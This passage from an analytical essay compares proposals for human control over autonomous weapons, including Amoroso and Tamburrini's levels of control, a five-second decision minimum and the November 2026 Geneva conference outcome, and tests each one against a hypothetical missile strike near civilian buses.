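In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that no single formula can suit every weapon. They criticise the Dutch approach of the time, under which commanders exercise control at the planning stage, because it works poorly if the weapon then looks for targets that nobody knew about during planning. They also reject a strict rule for all weapons, because it would apply equally to a drone searching for targets in a town and to a gun that shoots down incoming rockets.

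They start from what human control is for, and give the person three roles. As a fail-safe actor, the person prevents unlawful attacks when the machine goes wrong. As an accountability attractor, the person can answer for the attack. As a moral agency enactor, the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives and property. Amoroso and Tamburrini then adapt five levels of control from Noel Sharkey:

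1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target, but a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states may use a lower level of control only under exceptions agreed internationally. Level 3 might be acceptable for targets that planners have already identified and mapped, or for a search in a place where a person has confirmed that there are no civilians. Level 4 might be acceptable for systems that defend occupied sites and vehicles, such as Israel's Iron Dome. States could never use level 5. Weapons that loiter, work in a swarm or have learned how to make decisions are harder to predict, which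 is a strong reason to require more human control over them.

The missile strike as described is at level 4, since the missile attacks unless the controller stops it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow this because the strike is not defensive. The controller would at least have to approve the launcher as a target before the attack. If the launcher were too uncertain a target for the exception because it can drive away, a person would have to choose it.

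This would help with the early bus if the controller was asked for approval after noticing it. But the levels specify only who must act and in what order, not how close to impact. If the controller approved the strike on the launcher two minutes before impact, either bus would arrive after the approval. Approval at level 3 would then protect the passengers less than the ability to abort at level 4, unless the controller could also abort after approving. A fire-and-forget missile can qualify for level 1 if a person chose the particular launcher, even though nobody can intervene for the next two hours.

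A controller who serves as an accountability attractor may also end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. Amoroso and Tamburrini address this risk through the controller's other two roles, because a controller who cannot prevent an unlawful attack is not a fail-safe. They would also require training, and displays that explain why the machine is recommending an attack.

### Five seconds before a strike

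Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. The five seconds would start when the machine recommends the attack. This is the only proposal here that specifies a length of time for the human decision.

The evidence for the five-second figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. They suggest that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and gain little after about seven. Viteznik also cites combat identification research as a sign that long waits have drawbacks. In that research, soldiers became worse at telling friend from foe when position updates were delayed by ten seconds. The delay gave them older information, not more time to think, so the finding is weak evidence about how long a decision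 should take. She is more convincing when she calls five seconds a minimum that commanders could raise where there are many civilians.

Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress, as the government already does for some cyber operations and covert action. The rule would not apply to defences that must respond immediately. Viteznik's examples are systems that protect vehicles from rocket-propelled grenades within milliseconds and systems that intercept artillery shells and rockets.

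The organisation says that its rule would make human approval the normal arrangement, which suggests that an attack should not go ahead if the operator does not respond. But a law that required only a five-second wait would allow the weapon to fire without approval. In Trabucco's example, the Reaper drone waited about fourteen seconds, almost three times as long as such a law would require, and then fired without an answer from its operator.

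In the missile strike, the result depends on when the missile recognises the launcher. Suppose this happens 60 seconds before impact, just as the early bus stops. The five-second waiting period ends 55 seconds before impact, but the controller does not notice the bus until 45 seconds before. The force has therefore complied with the rule before the controller knows there is anything to decide. The passengers survive only if the controller can still abort, which the waiting period does not guarantee.

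With the late bus, the controller is five seconds too late. If a five-second wait postponed the impact after the bus had stopped, the controller would notice the bus exactly at the latest time for sending the order, with no time to decide. With a second person watching, who notices the bus in 8 seconds, there would be 7 seconds to decide instead of 2. A wait earlier in the flight would not help, since the bus would still stop 25 seconds before the postponed impact. For this case, a better rule would count backwards from the last moment when an order can still divert the missile. It would require somebody to be watching at that moment, and the missile to turn away or circle if the view was blocked.

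Missile defence shows why the exclusions are necessary. In a hypothetical case, a ship detects a missile 15 km away. If the missile travels at 300 metres a second, the ship has 50 seconds before impact, and a five-second wait uses a tenth of that time. At 900 metres a second, the ship has about 17 seconds, and the wait uses nearly a third. No defence could work with such a delay against a grenade that arrives in less than a second.

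The exclusions depend on the system correctly identifying an object as a missile. The Patriot that shot down the British Tornado had misclassified it as a missile. If the exclusion applied whenever the software reported an incoming missile, the crew would lose their protected time when the software mistook an aircraft for one. Viteznik uses the Tornado to argue for the rule, but the Patriot's crew had about a minute, so a five-second minimum would have made no difference. A force could reduce the danger by limiting the exclusion to times and places where no friendly or civilian aircraft are flying.

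The group would also make suppliers document a system's known failures and suitable uses before the Pentagon awards a contract. For the missile, this document should include the engineer's warning about civilians, which might protect the bus passengers better than the five seconds would.

### The same strike under each rule

The rules differ in which versions of the missile strike they would allow and in who would face an inquiry. In this example, the fire-and-forget missile also searches for the launcher it is meant to strike.

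| Rule | Missile with a controller | Fire-and-forget missile | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed after "appropriate" judgement | Allowed on the same condition | The commander and those who approved the weapon |
| ICRC recommendations | Doubtful beside a public road | More doubtful, since nobody can intervene | The commander, and a controller who could have intervened |
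| UN draft of December 2025 | Allowed if users can anticipate and limit its effects | Allowed on the same condition if it can deactivate itself | Each person for their own decisions |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Allowed only if a person chooses or approves the target | Forbidden | Whoever chose or approved the target |
| Five-second minimum | Allowed if the controller has five seconds | Needs a waiver | The controller, or the commander who waived the rule |

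The waiver helps accountability because it records who decided to do without a late human decision and requires that person to give a reason before anyone has died. Under the Directive, an investigator would have to reconstruct the commander's judgement afterwards.

### The November 2026 conference

States had a chance to turn the experts' text into a treaty at the convention's review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 developing an international instrument. States will decide whether to make it legally binding only after the group has drafted it.

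Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Reuters reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 countries ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Supporters argued that states had not written the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. ThePrint reports that some also wanted to close gaps in accountability, since the law places duties on states and people, not on machines. Austria added that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way.

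The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. In a working paper of 4 November, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the United States argued that existing law already applies, that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians when used properly. It also argued that states could adopt non-binding rules faster than a treaty, update them faster as technology changed, and avoid a separate set of rules for the countries that ratified a treaty. The United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument.

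Russia agreed that people must control autonomous weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and had earlier argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The American argument about updating is a good reason not to put a figure such as five seconds into a treaty, because better displays or faster missiles could soon make the figure wrong. It is a weaker reason to reject a general duty to ensure that a person can intervene where civilians may appear, because that duty would not become outdated so quickly. The argument about separate sets of rules also applies to the American proposal, since states could follow a non-binding instrument selectively too.

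The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the compromise a significant step after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC, which had wanted binding rules within a year, said it regretted the result. According to Reuters, some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, where a few opponents could not block an agreement. The main military powers might not join such an agreement, and their missiles would then remain subject only to existing law and their own policies.

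Whether an instrument is legally binding will affect who can be held to account. If a binding protocol required a working abort link for missiles fired near public roads, a state that fired one without it would break international law even if no civilians came by. If civilians were killed, their families could show a breach without proving that anyone had expected the deaths. A protocol could also oblige states to prosecute individuals, as the protocol on mines does for people who wilfully kill civilians in breach of it. A non-binding instrument could not create either kind of liability, although a military could copy its terms into its own orders and discipline officers who ignored them.
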